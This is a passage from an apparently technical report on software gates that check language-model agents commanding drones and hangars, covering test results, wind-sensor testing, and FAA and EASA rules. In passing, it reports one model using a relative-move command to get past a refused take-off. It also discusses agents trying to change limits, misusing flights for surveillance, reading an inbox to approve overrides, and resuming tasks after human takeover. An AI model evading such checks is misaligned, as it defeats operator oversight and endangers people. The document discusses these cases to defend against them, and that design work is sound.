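| Device Context Protocol | Recorded calls for a smart lamp | Rejected 138 of 138 calls without permission and 125 of 160 injection calls | Yang changed the checks after the first run |
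| PEACE | Simulated drones | Blocked some unsafe actions | No success rates, and only eight unsafe prompts |
| SINT | Gateway timing | 99% of checks took 5.1 ms or less | No attack results |

The timing results are more consistent. DroneServer's checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, and 95% of them took no more than 0.21. Logging each decision added about a millisecond. On the same small controller, a command and its reply took 15.60 milliseconds with Yang's protocol and 15.59 with a simpler one that had no safety checks.

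These delays were measured differently, so they don't show which gate is fastest. DroneServer's figure covers only the checks, Yang's includes transmission over a cable, and SINT's is for its slowest calls. All are much shorter than the time a model takes to decide. In Ramos Silva and Burke's main tests, the typical model took between 0.6 and 3 seconds per turn, so the added delay is not a good reason to leave out a gate.

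### The missing tests of wind and temperature

None of the tests of DroneServer, the Device Context Protocol or PEACE included a wind or temperature limit on a drone. Ramos Silva and Burke tested limits on altitude, speed and position. Their server does not use weather data during a mission, and they mention weather only as something a future version could consider. Iannoli and colleagues' irrigation task had a temperature threshold, but the model applied the rule itself and no gate checked the result.

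These studies therefore give no failure rate for a wind gate beneath a language model. The boundary results still offer some support for the design, because they show that ordinary code can block a model's command every time and almost instantly, and that the model can often continue the job afterwards. A wind check in the same position would work the same way if it had a correct reading.

Getting the wind reading has not been tested. In the boundary trials, the command contained the dangerous value, a point 50 kilometres away. A request to inspect the fence looks the same in a 5 m/s wind as in a 13 m/s wind, so the gate has to rely on a gauge to detect the danger. The gauge may be sheltered or frozen, or it may report an average that hides the gusts. Unlike a boundary, the wind can also change after the check.

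Temperature has similar problems, because heat from the hangar or the drone's own electronics can distort a sensor's reading. Blocking flights at a boundary, however many times, would not reveal a wrong wind or temperature reading. An operator who relies on a wind or temperature limit has to test the whole chain, from the sensor to the closed hangar, on the site's own equipment.

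## How can an operator show that the gate works, and what do the rules require?

The published tests leave out wind and temperature, so each operator has to produce that evidence for their own site. The work starts with a written list of hazards and the response that each one requires. For the fence inspection, part of the list might look like this:

| Hazard | Required response |
|---|---|
| Gusts exceed the limit for the route | Refuse the launch and keep the cover closed |
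| The wind rises while the cover opens | Close the cover without starting the motors |
| The wind reading is missing, frozen or more than ten seconds old | Refuse the launch |
| The wind rises in flight | Return while the battery still allows it |
| The cover jams while the drone is away | Fly to the alternate site |
| The agent tries to change a limit | Refuse and log the attempt |

Someone who did not write the gate should work out the expected test results from the drone's manual and the permit. If a tester copies them from the gate's configuration file, a wrong limit in the file will pass every test. The tester should record the date, the software version and the settings in use with each test result.

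### Testing the software

For a 40-metre flight, the gate's limit at the 2-metre gauge is 7.8 m/s. The tester feeds the gate readings of 7.7, 7.8 and 7.9 m/s and checks that it allows the first two launches and refuses the third. The ten-second age limit and the ten-minute reset need similar tests. These tests catch a `<` where the list requires `<=`, or a limit stored in knots, but they can't show whether 7.8 m/s is low enough.

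Hand-written tests mostly cover sequences of calls that the tester expects. A program can instead send the gate thousands of random sequences, with a simulated hangar and drone behind it. The tester only has to write a rule that must always hold, not predict each result. For example, the drone must never climb away from the pad unless a fresh wind reading was within the limit. This is a good way to find routes around the gate, such as the relative-move command that one model used after DroneServer refused its take-off.

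Random testing also finds faults that appear only occasionally. The Therac-25's software skipped its turntable check on one pass in 256. Ten tests at random moments would have had about a 4% chance of hitting such a pass, and 1,000 about a 98% chance. But a random wind speed is seldom exactly 7.8 m/s, so the threshold tests are still necessary. Random testing also can't reveal a breach of a rule that nobody wrote.

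Next, the tester feeds the gate bad data, such as a missing reading, a value that never changes, an old time stamp or two gauges that disagree. The tester should introduce each fault before launch, between the two wind checks and in flight, because the required response differs at each stage. The tester should also stop the gate program and unplug the network. These tests show only how the software handles the faults on the list, so they would have missed the warm barometer in Ramos Silva and Burke's real flights unless that fault was on the list.

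A computer can check every entry in the table of drone and hangar states. Suppose the software tracks seven drone states, five cover states, wind that is acceptable, too strong or unknown, and a link that is up or down. That makes 7 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations. With ten possible commands for each, there are 2,100 cases to check.

A program called a model checker can also follow every possible sequence of events through the table. (The "model" is the table, not a language model.) It can show that no sequence closes the cover on a landing drone, and that a flying drone always has a permitted way to land. But the result applies only to the table. If the cover sensor reports "open" when the cover is half open, the real hangar is in a state that the program never checked.

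The operator should rerun the software tests after every change. Ramos Silva and Burke run 937 short tests on each change to DroneServer's code, and 116 tests with a simulated aircraft every night. Three of the server's 98 tools still have no evidence specific to them. An operator whose fence site offers the agent five tools can test all of them.

The tester also has to look for ways into the system that bypass the gate. From a separate computer on the public internet, Ramos Silva and Burke scanned all 65,535 TCP ports on each of their five machines and found none open. Their evidence is weaker for UDP, the other common way of sending network data, because a UDP program that ignores a probe looks the same from outside as a blocked port. Many MAVLink links use UDP. They also recommend that people who did not build the server write the attacks, and a site could arrange the same for its own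 gate.

### Why engineers can verify the gate but not the model

The wind check in the pseudocode has only three outcomes. It refuses the launch because the reading is the wrong age, refuses it because the gust is above the limit, or allows it. An engineer can test all three because the same inputs always give the same result. The engineer can also show from the code that the launch function reaches the take-off command only after both wind checks have passed.

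For a language model, every prompt is a separate case. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, and real prompts are far longer. Engineers can test only a tiny sample of prompts, and the model has no short list of branches that would cover the rest. Ramos Silva and Burke call certifying a language-model commander an open problem in aviation.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes the same division for aircraft that use machine learning. Engineers verify the structure around the learned component, ideally with mathematical proof, and leave the component unverified.

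### Testing the equipment

Software tests replace the gauge, the cables and the hangar with simulations. To test the real ones, an engineer can remove the drone's propellers, disconnect the wind gauge and connect a signal generator in its place. Many industrial sensors send their readings as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If that range represents winds from 0 to 40 m/s, the current for a wind speed u is:

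I = 4 + 16 × u / 40

A signal of 7.08 milliamps represents a wind of 7.7 m/s, and 7.16 milliamps represents 7.9 m/s. The engineer sends each signal and checks whether the cover opens. Calm air gives 4 milliamps, while a broken cable gives zero, so the gate must refuse a launch at zero. In another trial, the engineer raises the signal to the equivalent of 9 m/s while the cover is opening. The cover should close again, and the motors should never start.

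These trials can reveal a wiring fault, a wrong scale or a slow cover sensor, but not a jammed or sheltered gauge, because the signal generator has replaced the gauge. If a hangar has a built-in gauge, the engineer may have no way to inject a signal, and can then test only the gauge connected to the custom gate.

A gauge can also jam months after the system has passed every test. A proof test is a scheduled check for faults that normal use doesn't show. If such faults occur at a rate λ and someone tests the gauge at intervals of T, the average probability that the gauge is faulty when the gate needs it is roughly:

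P ≈ λT / 2

The 2 is there because a fault can begin at any point between tests, so on average it lasts half the interval. The earlier calculation for two checks sharing a gauge assumed that the gauge reads too low on 1 demand in 200, or 0.5%. If a gauge jams once in ten years (an invented rate), yearly tests give a 5% probability that it is jammed when needed, ten times the assumed figure. Testing about every five weeks lowers the probability to 0.5%.

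A technician can test the wind gauge by comparing its readings with those of a calibrated portable gauge placed beside it on a windy day. A comparison in calm air shows little about how the gauge behaves at 8 m/s. To test the stop button, the technician presses it and confirms that the hangar rejects a task. A pilot should also practise taking over by radio during a test flight.

The formula assumes that each test finds every fault, but real tests miss some. A test can also create a fault if the technician forgets to reconnect the gauge. The last step of the test should therefore be to confirm that the gate is receiving live readings again.

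### Harmful flights that stay within the limits

A gate can pass all these tests while enforcing the wrong limits. The hazard list may leave out icing in fog, or the engineer may have used a wind formula for open fields at a site surrounded by trees. The operator can catch the second mistake by comparing the gate's estimates with the drone's in-flight wind readings. The operator can also find missing hazards by reviewing near misses and other sites' incidents.

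Some flights do harm without breaking any physical limit. An agent could hover the drone outside a neighbour's bedroom or follow a person along the fence, all in light wind and well inside the boundary. It could also repeat the inspection so often that the battery is flat when a real alarm comes. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that a server can refuse an unsafe command it can characterise, but cannot guarantee the commander's intent.

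The operator can guard against some of these harms with ordinary checks that limit the agent to stored routes, fix the camera's direction on each route and cap the number of flights a day. A person still has to decide whether the stored routes are reasonable and look through the log and images for misuse that the checks don't cover.

### US rules for remote flights

When the fence operator is in another town, the drone flies beyond visual line of sight. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) reports that most commercial flights of this kind in the United States need an individual waiver from the current rules, Part 107. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a new framework, Part 108, in August 2025.

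Part 108 was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that it had been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations, since 10 July. In January, the FAA had reopened public comment on right of way and on how aircraft make themselves visible electronically (FAA, 2026, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*).

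Under the proposal, manufacturers would test each aircraft against industry standards and set its operating limitations, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Higher-risk operators would need a certificate and an operations supervisor, who would make sure flights stay within those limitations. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. If a manufacturer lists an aircraft's wind rating as a limitation, a tested gate would help the supervisor enforce it.

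Operators would also have to keep flight records and report unplanned landings and unauthorised access to their networks, so the gate's log would be useful to them.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 could rule out many of the hangars now on sale. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), the proposal would accept only aircraft made in the United States or in countries with a suitable airworthiness agreement, and no such agreement covered drones at the time. If the final rule keeps that provision, operators could not use DJI's Chinese-made drones under Part 108.

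### The European risk assessment

In the European Union, an operator planning a remote flight like the fence inspection usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The standard method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It rates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, then sets safety objectives to match. One objective is to define measurable weather limits and keep to them, and test results from a wind gate are direct evidence that the operator meets it.

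The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted SORA 2.5 in September 2025 but kept version 2.0 in force (*ED Decision 2025/018/R*, 2025). National authorities manage the change, and Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) set 31 March 2026 as the last day for new applications based on version 2.0. Norwegian permits last two years, so some operators may fly under the older version into 2028.

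SORA's containment requirements are meant to keep a drone from leaving its approved airspace and reaching people or aircraft nearby. They are stricter for larger drones and busier surroundings. At the stricter levels, no single failure may take the drone beyond a buffer around that airspace. The geofences in the tool server and the autopilot both use the aircraft's estimate of its own position, so one wrong estimate can defeat both. An operator at these levels may therefore need a separate system that ends the flight.

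One EASA method for demonstrating containment capped the probability of leaving the airspace at 1 in 10,000 per flight hour. In comments published by EASA, the industry group Alliance for New Mobility Europe objected that this figure was inconsistent with the version of SORA at the time, and EASA partly accepted the comment. To demonstrate the figure with 95% confidence through flight tests alone, an operator would need about 30,000 flight hours without an exit. A small site would have to rely on analysis of the design instead.

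### Standards and laws for the equipment

The aviation standard closest to this design is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers run-time assurance, the approach behind the Simplex architecture. Engineers can use it instead of full assurance at the design stage, or alongside it. The standard suits the in-flight monitor better than the launch gate, and following it does not by itself give an operator permission to fly.

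The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Aviation law covers most of the drone's safety, but a hangar with a motorised cover probably counts as machinery. Under the regulation, software sold separately can be a safety component. Safety components that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" need an outside assessment. A gate that compares a wind reading with a fixed limit is not in that group, which is another reason to keep the language model out of the decision.

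The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need outside assessment. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for such systems start on 2 August 2028. The Act applies to drones mainly through future aviation rules, which must take its requirements into account.

None of these rules makes a language model responsible for a flight.

| Rule | How it treats language models | Who is responsible |
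|---|---|---|
| Part 107 | No specific requirements | The remote pilot in command |
| Part 108, as proposed | The FAA's fact sheet does not mention them | Mainly the operating organisation, according to DLA Piper |
| SORA | No specific requirements | The operator and the remote pilot |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Its keywords include machine learning but not language models, as listed by ASTM | Aviation rules decide |
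| Machinery Regulation | Covers some machine learning in safety functions | The manufacturer, for the equipment |
| AI Act | Sets duties for makers of general-purpose models, which include large language models | Makers and users of AI, for their own duties |

### Who may exceed a limit in an emergency?

A pilot may have to break a limit in flight to avoid something worse, such as landing on a busy road. Part 107 lets the remote pilot in command depart from its rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. This exception does not cover launching in strong wind because a job is urgent.

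The pilot needs a control that bypasses both the agent and the gate. According to DLA Piper, some commenters on Part 108 objected that flight coordinators would lose direct manual control and give only high-level commands through automated systems. Once a person takes over, the gate should refuse all the agent's commands to that drone until the person hands it back. Otherwise, an agent still trying to finish the inspection could send the drone back to the fence.

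Launching above the gate's threshold needs a stricter rule. Suppose the operator's winter wind limit is 10 m/s, the permit allows 11 and the maker's rating is 12. Gusts reach 10.6 m/s, and a walker is missing near the site. The chief pilot could reasonably approve one search flight without a second approver, because finding one might take too long. An overdue fence inspection would not justify the same exception. The approval should cover one drone and one route, expire after ten minutes and never allow a launch in winds above the permit limit or the maker's rating.

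The agent may ask for an override but can't approve one, as with changes to a threshold. The chief pilot could approve the launch with a physical security key, on a computer the agent can't reach. A code sent by email is less safe, because an agent that emails inspection reports may also be able to read the inbox. The approval screen should show the wind reading and the limit directly from the gate, since the agent's summary could be wrong.

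The operator should review every override afterwards. If the chief pilot needs one every week, the winter limit is probably too low, and the operator should change it through the normal two-person process.
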